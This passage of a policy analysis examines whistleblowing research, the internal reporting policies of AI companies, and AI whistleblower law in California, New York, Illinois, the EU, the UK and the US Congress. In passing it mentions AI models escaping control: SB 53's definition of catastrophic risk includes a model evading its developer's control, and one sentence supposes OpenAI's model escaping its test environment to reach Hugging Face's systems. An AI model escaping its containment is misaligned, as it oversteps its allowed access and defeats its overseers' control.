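People were less inclined to report wrongdoing outside their organisation if it had clear standards, local and senior managers set a good example, staff could discuss ethical problems, and wrongdoers were punished. They were more inclined to do so where wrongdoing was more visible to colleagues and managers. Kaptein had expected this, because more people then know about the problem and managers cannot claim ignorance. An AI company could have fewer potential leakers by letting fewer staff see its safety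 tests, but fewer people could then notice a dangerous result.

These effects were small. Kaptein's model explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in people's inclination to report outside the organisation, compared with 23 per cent for reporting to a manager. Most of the variation in outside reporting therefore comes from factors he did not measure, such as how serious the wrongdoing is.

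He also deliberately measured intentions, although they are a poor guide to behaviour. Everyone can say what they would do, whereas people who describe a past decision may misremember it or justify it after the fact, and would also have to recall the culture at the time. A survey taken at a single moment cannot separate cause from effect, and he accepts that reporting may change a culture as well as be changed by it.

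*How Much You See Is How You Respond* (Kaptein, 2020), a later study of 3,076 American employees, found that the more often people had seen unethical behaviour, the more they intended to report it outside the company. Their intention to report internally fell as the behaviour became more frequent, but at a slowing rate. This complicates any comparison between companies, because a company where wrongdoing is common probably has poor channels as well. Researchers who don't measure the wrongdoing may blame the channels for outside reports that the wrongdoing caused.

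Vandekerckhove and Phillips instead criticize most research for treating whistleblowing as a single decision. Kaptein's respondents could say they would tell both a manager and an outsider, but he did not ask what they would do if the manager ignored them, which is the decision a good internal channel is supposed to change.

### Regulators as a stand-in for the press

Researchers often measure "external" whistleblowing as a whole, or count reports to regulators, because disclosures to the media are rare. These measures are a particular problem in a tiered regime, where the law is meant to steer people to a regulator before the press.

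Suppose that 100 of a country's whistleblowers go to a regulator each year and 10 go to the press. The government then makes the regulator easier to reach and better at its job, after which 130 go to the regulator and 5 to the press. Leaks to the press have halved, but total external reports have risen from 110 to 135. A researcher who counted only the total would conclude that the reform had failed. If the containment claim is right, this pattern should appear whenever a better regulator draws people away from the press.

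Regulators' figures also depend on how much goes wrong. Kaptein cites research by Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti on construction companies. Companies with a poor safety climate had more injuries but hid a larger share of them from the authorities, so they reported about as many as companies with a good safety climate. Report counts alone would have made the two groups look equally safe and equally honest.

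The best causal evidence on regulators concerns publicity. *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) uses a cutoff rule that OSHA followed when issuing press releases about workplaces that had broken safety rules. Workplaces just above and just below the cutoff should be much alike, so chance largely decides which of them get a press release. After a release, whistleblower tips rose by about 15 per cent at nearby workplaces in the same industry. The rise was larger if the release highlighted OSHA's whistleblowing programme or if the news media covered it.

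The extra tips led to more inspections, more detected violations and fewer injuries. But Heese and Leonelli measured tips to a regulator, not leaks, so the additional whistleblowers might otherwise have gone to a newspaper or said nothing. Their results do show that publicity about wrongdoing can bring more people to the regulatory tier.

Research on Germany's federal reporting office leaves a similar gap. Ralf Kölbel of LMU Munich examined the office's first 18 months, from July 2023 to December 2024, when it received 2,212 reports. According to EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *Empirical Study Reveals Limited Enforcement Impact for Federal External Whistleblowing Office*, the office initially judged that 63 per cent of these might involve punishable conduct, but it forwarded only 342 cases to other authorities. It may have had good reasons to close many of the others. To test whether the office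 kept information out of public view, a researcher would have to find the people behind the closed cases and ask whether they went to the press.

### The EU's uneven deadlines

The EU directive has created better conditions for a test, because it required thousands of companies to set up channels at different times. Only four countries passed their laws by the December 2021 deadline, according to the Whistleblowing International Network, and Estonia and Poland were three years late. Researchers could compare outside disclosures in countries that already had the new rules with disclosures in countries that did not yet have them.

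EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *EU Directive spurs surge in whistleblowing reports* cites an industry benchmark in which the median European organisation received 0.53 internal reports per 100 employees in 2022 and 0.63 in 2023. In the UK, where the directive does not apply, the median fell from 0.53 to 0.43. This is consistent with the directive encouraging internal reporting, but two years of medians are weak evidence, and the benchmark does not cover leaks.

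More recent figures are higher. NAVEX's *EU Whistleblower Directive in 2026*, from a company that sells reporting systems, gives a median of 0.85 reports per 100 employees in continental Europe and 1.86 in North America.

Even with good data on leaks, a comparison between countries would be seriously flawed because the directive introduced internal channels, protection from retaliation and a protected route to the press all at once. If leaks rose, the new route to the press might have caused the increase, while the internal channels might have limited it.

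One way to avoid this problem is to compare companies that had different deadlines because of their size. In Denmark, according to the law firm DLA Piper, companies with 250 or more employees had to have an internal channel by 17 December 2021, while those with 50 to 249 had two more years. During those two years, a company with 260 employees needed a channel and one with 240 did not, but staff at both had much the same legal rights because the directive's protection from retaliation does not depend on the employer's size. If channels keep information inside companies, the larger companies should have had fewer leaks per whistleblower in that period.

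No one appears to have published such a comparison for leaks. One of the newest cross-country surveys, in the 2026 book by Lewis and colleagues, covers Denmark, England, Ireland and Norway. It measures whether managers have whistleblowing procedures, protect whistleblowers and think well of whistleblowing, but not whether staff disclosed information outside their organization.

A legal duty to have a channel also does not guarantee a good one. The VoiceGuard project interviewed 16 whistleblowers and 32 professionals who support them in six EU countries, and concluded that internal channels often amounted to "compliance theatre". If many Danish companies set up a hotline that nobody answered, the comparison would measure the effect of the legal duty but provide little evidence about a working channel.

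### How many whistleblowers a study needs

The rarity of media disclosures makes all of this harder. Suppose that about 1 per cent of whistleblowers go to the media, as in the Australian surveys, and that a better channel would cut this to 0.5 per cent. Researchers want to compare a group of whistleblowers who had the better channel with a group who did not. By convention, they accept a 5 per cent risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The number of whistleblowers they need in each group is approximately:

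n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares who go to the media in the two groups. The value 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent risk and 0.84 to the 80 per cent chance. With shares of 0.01 and 0.005, n is about 4,700 in each group, and the researchers would expect about 47 media disclosures in one group and 23 or 24 in the other.

The same formula shows why researchers prefer other outcomes. The starting shares in this table come from the second Australian project, and the decreases are hypothetical.

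| Outcome | Share without the better channel | Share with it | Whistleblowers needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went to the media | 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| Went to the media | 1% | 0.1% | 1,100 |
| Went to a regulator | 16% | 8% | 260 |
| Went outside at all | 28% | 14% | 130 |

A study with 260 whistleblowers in each group could detect a halving of reports to regulators, but would be very unlikely to detect a halving of leaks. Even with 500 in each group, it would detect that fall in leaks only about 15 per cent of the time. Finding no effect on leaks in such a study would therefore be very weak evidence against the containment claim.

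Whistleblowers are also a minority of employees. In the second Australian project, about 24 per cent of respondents were whistleblowers whose reporting paths the researchers knew. At that rate, a study comparing two groups of 4,700 whistleblowers would have to survey about 39,000 people. In the Danish case, the study would need responses from every employee at about 80 companies on each side of the 250-employee threshold.

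These figures are optimistic because the formula treats each whistleblower as independent. Colleagues share the same managers and often know about the same problem, so one scandal can produce several leaks. With 50 whistleblowers per company and a correlation of just 0.02 between colleagues, the required sample almost doubles. The sample must also be larger if some of the new channels don't work. If only half worked, the average rate would fall from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent, and each group would need about 22,000 whistleblowers before allowing for correlation between colleagues.

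Researchers could encourage honest answers about secret leaks by randomising some of the answers. Each person privately tosses two coins, answers "yes" after two heads and "no" after two tails, and tells the truth otherwise. A "yes" then incriminates nobody, but researchers can still estimate the true share of leakers because they know how many "yes" answers to expect from the coins alone. The coins add so much random noise that researchers would need more than 470,000 whistleblowers in each group to detect a fall in that share from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

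A single AI company could learn very little about its channels by counting leaks. If a company had 5,000 employees and they went to the media as often as the people in the Australian survey did, it would have about ten disclosures. It might then improve its channels and have five disclosures over the next period of the same length. But even if the improvement had no effect, chance alone would split the 15 disclosures at least that unevenly between the two periods about 30 per cent of the time.

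## Reporting concerns inside AI companies

Outsiders can learn little about a company's internal reporting channel from its leak count, so they mostly have to judge the channel by the terms the company publishes. In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy, and Anthropic published part of its own in December 2025. Staff at both companies can report anonymously. But the people who handle safety concerns are close to the executives whose decisions staff may be challenging, and neither company regularly publishes how many reports it receives or how it responds to them.

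### OpenAI's two kinds of report

Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), staff could report concerns to their manager, human resources, the legal team or an anonymous hotline called the Integrity Line. Critics objected to the legal team's role. Transformer pointed out that the same lawyers would have to respond on the company's behalf if a concern turned into a dispute.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which replaced the previous policy in January, puts the compliance team in charge of the hotline. It also now separates misconduct from what OpenAI calls AI safety concerns. Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, or creating a health and safety risk at work. An AI safety concern is any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers or society, for example because safeguards against a known misuse are weak, even if nobody has broken a rule.

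OpenAI makes firmer promises about how it handles reports of misconduct. It aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days, unless there are extenuating circumstances. An investigator gathers documents and interviews the people involved. For some types of complaint, the company may check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after it closes the case.

OpenAI prefers staff to raise AI safety concerns with colleagues in the normal course of work, because judging such concerns takes a lot of context. Anyone who is uncomfortable with that, or thinks the issue needs more attention, can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line. Compliance consults experts and can refer the matter to senior leaders, the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. It promises to notify anyone who reported anonymously once the review is over, but sets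 no deadline.

This review checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and is not a formal investigation. That limit is partly sensible, since a compliance officer is badly placed to overrule a safety team on whether a model is ready. But an employee who thinks the decision is dangerous may learn only that the right people made it. OpenAI warns that some concerns will not be resolved to the employee's complete satisfaction, and dissatisfied employees are the most likely to take the matter further.

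The category of a report can determine how long an employee waits for an update. The engineer who found that hundreds of people could copy her company's model weights would be reporting misconduct if those people had bypassed access controls, and she could expect an update within 30 days. If managers had deliberately given them all access, she would probably be raising an AI safety concern and could wait indefinitely.

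The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) had reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy with outside experts and sent the company 13 recommendations. According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the new version at least partly follows eight of them, though OpenAI said it was already rewriting the policy when the recommendations arrived. AIWI called the new version the most comprehensive policy from any frontier AI company, but found no right of appeal, no direct route to the board's safety committee and no commitment to the monthly updates that California law requires. AIWI also could not tell how independent Compliance is from the legal team and the executives.

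OpenAI tells staff that they are always free to go to an outside authority without notifying the company first, but it lists media leaks as an example of misconduct. Only its appendix for EU staff explains that the law sometimes protects public disclosure. The appendix misleadingly suggests that an unanswered internal report may be enough to gain that protection, whereas the ordinary route in the EU directive requires a report to an authority. An engineer who relied on the appendix could go to the press too early and lose her protection, unless her country's law is more generous than the directive.

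### Anthropic's narrower policy

Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) notes that Anthropic had not published its policies on other misconduct. AIWI credited the company with publishing without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. Staff can report anonymously through software from an outside supplier, NAVEX. The reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder.

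The same officer approves decisions to develop and release models. An employee who believes Anthropic broke its rules by releasing a model might therefore be complaining to the person who approved it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* now gives staff a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Under the December 2025 terms, such complaints went to Anthropic's president, who is the chief executive's sister. The change helps, although the board member can be part of the company's management.

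Anthropic also promises to update its board every quarter on reports of possible breaches, substantiated or not. That makes it harder for one executive to bury a report. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, but the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, gave it no points on deadlines for acknowledging reports or giving feedback.

Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* describes two other ways for staff to raise concerns that fall outside the Responsible Scaling Policy: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of the company's services and a forum for suggesting safety improvements. But Anthropic reserves the anonymous channel for possible breaches of its safety commitments, so the channel covers less whenever the company weakens or drops a commitment. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) criticises Anthropic, OpenAI, Google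 DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier pledges to pause development. OpenAI's category of AI safety concerns does not require a broken rule, so it does not narrow when the company drops a pledge.

Anthropic shares unredacted reports on the risks of its models with at least 200 employees, which gives them the information they would need to spot a breach. It expects them to object if the public version leaves out too much. Sharing the reports this widely also means more people could leak hazardous capability information.

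### How other companies compare

AIWI's *AI labs' internal channels*, a review of what seven frontier AI labs disclose, found that the labs differ widely in what staff can report, how well they protect staff from retaliation and how independent the reviews of staff reports are. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scores nine companies individually. It rates each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points, using public documents and the companies' survey answers, and gives 0 where it has no information. The scores below are from late 2025.

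| Company | What it has published | Late 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its safety rules | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Full policy | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | Code of conduct and harassment policy | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | No policy | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Alibaba's code of ethics | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mistral | No policy | – | 0.5 |
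| DeepSeek | No policy | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Z.ai | No policy | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The score gaps between the top three mean little. For example, the institute gave OpenAI 0 for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI describes a hotline that lets investigators exchange messages with people who stay anonymous. Changing that score to 10 would raise OpenAI's total to about 5.6. The institute also gave OpenAI full marks for a separate channel for complaints about executives, although the 2026 policy lists no board member as a recipient. A low score may also reflect missing information. Z.ai skipped the survey's questions on whistleblowing, so it may have protections that outsiders don't know about.

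Companies can also claim more protection in surveys than their rules provide. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all claimed to fully protect staff who report concerns externally when internal channels fail. The question gave journalists as one example of an external recipient, but OpenAI's explanatory note mentioned only government agencies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also acknowledged having confidentiality clauses that could limit public disclosure.

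Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement clauses, which forbid people to criticise a company, in ways that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. The promise does not permit anyone to publish secrets, so a former employee could probably say that Anthropic's safeguards are too weak, but might still break a duty of confidentiality by releasing the test results that prove it.

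Meta's score more than doubled, partly because it gave the Future of Life Institute more details about its policy. Meta is also developing a channel for AI risks that would ultimately send reports to its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk. Yet Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who wrote a critical book about the company. A British member of parliament said Wynn-Williams faced a fine of $50,000 for each breach, according to the institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025). Meta replied that she had signed the agreement voluntarily.

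None of the nine companies scored any points for measuring how well its channel works. In an earlier review, Anthropic informally shared some information about how its channel was used, but not the regular figures AIWI has asked for. Such figures are common elsewhere. AIWI's *AI Companies* cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54 per cent of which published whistleblowing statistics.

There is also little data on what AI employees think of these channels. AIWI developed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at six companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. It asks whether they have concerns they could raise, what stops them from speaking up and which channels they know about. AIWI plans to publish a report, but the report will not compare companies, so it will not show whether staff trust the better-rated policies more.

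AIWI has so far released its insider evidence as interviews and quotations, without percentages, so the evidence cannot show how common it is to fear using official channels. AIWI reports that a large share of the current and former insiders it interviewed did not know about their company's internal system or did not understand it. One respondent to an anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation" for using official channels. A former insider said that managers automatically found out who had taken training on whistleblowing.

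### Reasons for distrust

Some of the distrust goes back to OpenAI's former exit agreements. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left the company in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. He refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticising OpenAI for life. By refusing, he risked losing vested (already earned) equity that he estimated at about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

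After the news site Vox reported on the agreements that May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that contained the power to cancel equity and bore his signature. OpenAI promised former staff that it would not use this power, and released most of them from the ban on criticism. In July, insiders complained that OpenAI's agreements seemed to require them to get permission before approaching regulators. OpenAI denied that it had ever barred such reports, and published its whistleblowing policy three months later.

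In its 2025 survey answers, OpenAI said that it now uses non-disparagement clauses only in specific cases where both sides agree not to criticise each other. But it can still dismiss most of its US employees without giving a reason, and a dismissed employee may lose valuable unvested equity. Anthropic has promised that any non-disparagement clause it offers will not stop people from revealing that the clause exists. OpenAI's old agreements did forbid this, which helped to keep them secret for years.

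The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, is harder to interpret. She had opposed plans for an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotica. OpenAI fired her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence, and told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false", according to The Currency's *OpenAI executive who opposed adult mode fired for sexual discrimination*. TechSpot's *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT adult mode fired* cites reports that the decision was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

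No public evidence settles the dispute. OpenAI would find it hard to release details without exposing the colleague who complained, so even a justified dismissal could look like retaliation to other staff. As far as is publicly known, Beiermeister raised her objections as part of her job and did not use the Integrity Line. OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns this way, but it means that managers know who objected.

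Leak tracing could make staff even more cautious. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* summarises a report by The Information, a technology news site, citing a person familiar with the matter. When an article about OpenAI's internal affairs appears, the security team reportedly gives the text to a custom version of ChatGPT that can search company documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. The system then identifies files or channels that contain the published information and who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

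Such a search can narrow the suspects quickly. Suppose an article includes one detail from a memo that 200 people could open and another from a Slack channel with 50 members. If only eight people had access to both, investigators can start with them. An employee who had already emailed her manager about the problem would stand out even more, because her email would match the article. The tool could therefore discourage people who are considering going to the press from reporting internally first, as tiered rules encourage them to do.

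Companies have legitimate reasons to look for leakers. Someone who sells model weights to a foreign government may leave the same traces as someone who exposes a falsified safety test, and investigators may not know which it is until they have found the person. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lists legal obligations, trade secrets, personal privacy and the risk of harmful use as reasons for withholding parts of the company's risk reports from the public. Transformer notes that executives also worry that staff could release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing. None of these reasons requires a company to hide its reporting policy, which describes procedures and not technology. Yet one AI company, which AIWI has not named, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for companies to publish such policies.

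Some whistleblower advocates tell people to avoid internal channels altogether. The National Whistleblower Center, an American non-profit, gives this advice especially where a company's lawyers handle the reports. AIWI cites research in which internal whistleblowers accounted for more than 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. That figure does not show how much internal reporting raises the risk of retaliation, because most people report internally first and would make up most of the cases even if every route were equally risky. Employers also cannot easily punish someone for a confidential report to a regulator if they never learn about the report.

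### Sending sensitive concerns to internal audit

Companies could make the internal tier more independent by sending highly sensitive concerns to their internal auditors, who check whether the company manages its risks properly. Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that these auditors could act as a contact point for whistleblowers. Internal auditors report to the board, usually through its audit committee, rather than to the managers whose work they examine.

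If the engineer took her concern about the model weights to an internal auditor, the auditor could inspect the access records without identifying her to her managers. The audit committee would then learn that hundreds of people could copy the weights, and could order the security team to fix the problem by a set date. The auditor could later check that the team had fixed it. Nobody outside the company would need to know about the weakness while it still existed.

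Giving an auditor a duty to report directly to the board would be a real change for both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's Compliance team may tell the board's audit committee about serious misconduct, but it decides when to do so. At Anthropic, a report about a breach can go straight to an executive, but the board hears about it in a quarterly update. The auditor's duty would leave executives less room to delay or soften a concern.

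Schuett accepts that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it works only if the auditors are good enough to spot bad practices. AI companies would need auditors who understand model evaluations and security, or who can consult experts without revealing who raised the concern. In a small research team, a description of the problem may be enough to identify that person. The board may also have approved the decision the employee objects to. If it hears the auditor's findings and decides to accept the risk, the employee has nobody else to tell inside the company.

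## Where AI workers can report outside the company

An employee whose company won't fix a danger can report it to a public authority, but few are ready to deal with it. The European Union has a specialist office that accepts anonymous reports and can fine AI companies. California protects some warnings about catastrophic dangers even if nobody has broken the law, though the officials who receive them may be unable to do much. A federal bill has been before the US Congress since May 2025. The UK has no official recipient specifically for AI safety concerns.

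### California's general law

Most frontier AI companies have their headquarters in California. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code forbids employers in every industry from retaliating against an employee who reports a suspected breach of federal, state or local law to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken the law, and may go to the government without trying the company first.

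Even specialists can overlook this law. Responding to the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), LawAI pointed out that the group, which advised California's governor on frontier AI, had left the law out.

Employees can also call a whistleblower hotline run by California's Attorney General, who must refer calls to the appropriate authority. If an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report, state law presumes that the report was the reason unless the employer shows otherwise. The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 per violation. That is 0.002 per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, so the employee's own lawsuit is probably the greater deterrent.

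Section 1102.5 has two large gaps for AI workers. It excludes contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models for dangerous behaviour. It also covers only reports of suspected breaches of law. If a company legally released a model that it knew could help make bioweapons, the section would not protect an employee who warned the government.

### What SB 53 adds

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) partly fills the second gap. It has been in force since January 2026 and applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties. At the end of that month, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only two publicly known developers above the computing threshold, OpenAI and xAI. Others may have crossed it since.

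The law turns many safety failures into breaches that any employee can report under section 1102.5. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They also must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. LawAI notes that employees can for the first time correct their company's public claims about its safety framework, but only by telling the authorities.

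SB 53 also protects some employees who report a danger even if no one has broken the law. They must be "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" and have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

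- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This definition leaves out some serious dangers. LawAI points out that it does not cover a cyberattack of any size if a human directs it, and may not cover hundreds of deaths that happen separately. An expected toll of 49 people also falls below the threshold. Safety researchers can rarely put a reliable number on a new kind of danger, so they may not know whether the law protects them until a court decides. To be protected, someone who had foreseen that OpenAI's model would escape its test environment and reach Hugging Face's systems would have needed grounds to expect mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss.

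It is also unclear who counts as a covered employee. LawAI thinks a broad reading could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, while a narrow one might include only safety team members who work on catastrophic risks.

For the engineer who found that hundreds of people could copy her company's model weights, the grounds for a report depend on the company's framework. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it secures unreleased weights against theft by insiders and outsiders. If her company promised tight limits on access there, she can report a breach of the law without showing that a catastrophe is likely. If the framework is vague, she has to rely on the danger test, which covers risks from storing a model but would require her to explain how stolen weights could lead to harm on the required scale. Because the company writes the framework,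 it has some control over what its staff can safely report.

Employees using SB 53's danger test can report to the Attorney General, a "federal authority" or certain people inside the company. SB 53 doesn't define "federal authority", and LawAI doubts that the term includes members of Congress. The list omits the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the companies' own incident reports. An employee could still report a breach of law to it under section 1102.5. Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 explicitly protects employees who go to the press.

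### The internal channel and the right to sue

Large developers must also give covered employees an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and share reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report. The channel must be "reasonable", but SB 53 doesn't define that term, so a company might be able to put its own lawyers in charge of the channel.

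An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for her belief. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and punished her. LawAI adds that nothing explicitly stops a company from trying to identify who made an internal report, which may not be hard if only 30 people have access to the channel.

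Employees who qualify have a strong position in court. They must show that their report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. A judge can also grant temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the alleged retaliation would frighten other staff into silence. Temporary relief could matter more to an AI worker than money several years later.

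### What the amendments changed

An early California State Assembly analysis of the bill described protections for both employees and contractors. A later Assembly analysis lists the removal of contractors among several changes that narrowed the bill. Legislators also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards.

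Removing protection for contractors is the most damaging of these changes to the whistleblower provisions. LawAI had called the range of people covered by the earlier version "close to ideal" because it included contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers. Outside testers may be the first to see that a model is dangerous, and they have less job security than the employees the final law protects.

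But other parts of the bill became stronger. The draft that LawAI analysed in 2025 required a risk to more than 100 people, twice the final threshold. It also banned company rules and policies that prevented whistleblowing but did not mention contracts, so LawAI warned that it probably wouldn't cover individual nondisclosure agreements. The final text also bans contracts that prevent whistleblowing. SB 53 protects an employee who can show that her company broke its published framework, though "illusion" is a fair description of what it offers a contractor.

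### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have passed similar frontier AI laws, both of which take effect at the start of 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) says SB 53 inspired them. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, but AI workers there can use section 740 of the state's Labor Law.

Section 740 protects employees, former employees and independent contractors who reasonably believe that their employer is breaking the law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It sets no minimum number of deaths, and LawAI notes that significant harm to one person can be enough. Workers must normally make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body. They can skip this step in some cases, for example if the danger is imminent and serious or they reasonably expect the employer to destroy evidence.

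Illinois also has a general whistleblower law, which protects an employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". The law also covers reports of state law violations, so an employee who reports a breach of the new frontier AI law, SB 315, to the government should be protected. It is less clear whether SB 315 itself gives AI workers any further protection.

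A safety researcher may therefore have wider protection in New York or Illinois than in California, where most of the companies are. Her protection usually depends more on where she works than on where the company has its headquarters, so two members of the same remote team who see the same test result could have different rights to report it.

### The EU's AI Office

Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU AI Act has applied the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. Before then, the directive protected workers who reported a breach of the Act only if the breach also fell within an area the directive already covered, such as product safety.

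The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models, opened its reporting tool on 24 November 2025. For more than eight months, AI workers who used it lacked the protection that Article 87 now provides. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, describe the tool as the world's first whistleblowing channel specialised in AI. Two of them, Koch and Ganz, advised on its development.

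People can submit reports in any official EU language. The tool encrypts what they send and lets officials ask questions and send updates while the reporter stays anonymous. This two-way contact is particularly useful for AI concerns, because an official may need to ask how a test worked before judging whether its result is alarming.

The AI Act imposes broad duties on companies whose models pose systemic risks, and it sets no minimum number of casualties for a report. It presumes these risks in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The companies must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and adequately secure the model and its physical infrastructure. The engineer could report the badly protected weights as a breach of the security duty, without having to predict what a thief would do with them.

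The AI Office also has more power than any other recipient in this comparison. Since August 2026, the Commission, acting through the office, has been able to demand documents, test models and require companies to reduce serious risks. It can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the EU market. Fines for companies that provide general-purpose models can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Officials must protect the trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain.

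However, most employees of the leading American companies work outside the EU. An engineer in San Francisco can use the tool, but the directive works through the national laws of EU countries, which would not normally govern her employment contract. Even if the office fixed the problem she reported, it might not be able to stop her employer from firing her.

People who report to EU bodies have the same protection as those who report to a national authority. But the directive sets feedback deadlines for national authorities, so it is less clear when a worker would be free to go to the press if the AI Office didn't respond. A cautious worker in the EU might report to a national authority as well.

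### The UK's missing recipient

The UK's list of prescribed persons has no entry for AI safety and does not include the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. A worker at an AI company reporting a dangerous model to the institute would therefore have to rely on section 43G or 43H of the Employment Rights Act, which also govern disclosures to a newspaper. A tribunal would probably consider the institute a much more reasonable choice than a newspaper, but the worker would still have to meet several conditions that do not apply to reports to a prescribed person.

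Some listed bodies cover part of the problem. The Information Commissioner, for example, can receive concerns about personal data, so the engineer could report her company's weak security if it also exposed users' conversations. A concern about model weights alone would be harder to fit within the Commissioner's field.

The entries for health and safety are the closest match for a dangerous model. They cover ways that people's work may affect the health or safety of the public. But local councils, rather than the national Health and Safety Executive, generally enforce these rules in offices. Read literally, the list might send a London researcher who fears that a model could help make a bioweapon to council officers who would have little idea what to do with an evaluation of a language model.

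Members of parliament are prescribed persons too, but only for matters that another entry on the list already covers. Even an MP who knows a lot about AI is therefore not a prescribed person for AI concerns outside those entries. The worker has some leeway, because she only needs to reasonably believe that the matter is within the recipient's field.

Ministers could add the AI Security Institute to the list of prescribed persons by order, without a new Act of Parliament. Workers could then report to a body with technical expertise, on easier terms than for public disclosure. The institute cannot order a company to withdraw a model or improve its security, so it would have to persuade the company or pass the concern to a body with the power to act.

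### The federal bill

The United States has no general federal law that protects private-sector whistleblowers, only statutes for particular industries and subjects, such as rail safety and securities fraud. An AI employee who believes her company has misled investors about safety can go to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which accepts anonymous reports through a lawyer and can pay rewards from the fines that follow. SEC rules also forbid companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting the agency. But reporting to the SEC may not help an employee who believes a model is dangerous if the company has told its investors the truth.

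Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from the Office of Senator Chris Coons, cites companies' restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements as a reason for the bill.

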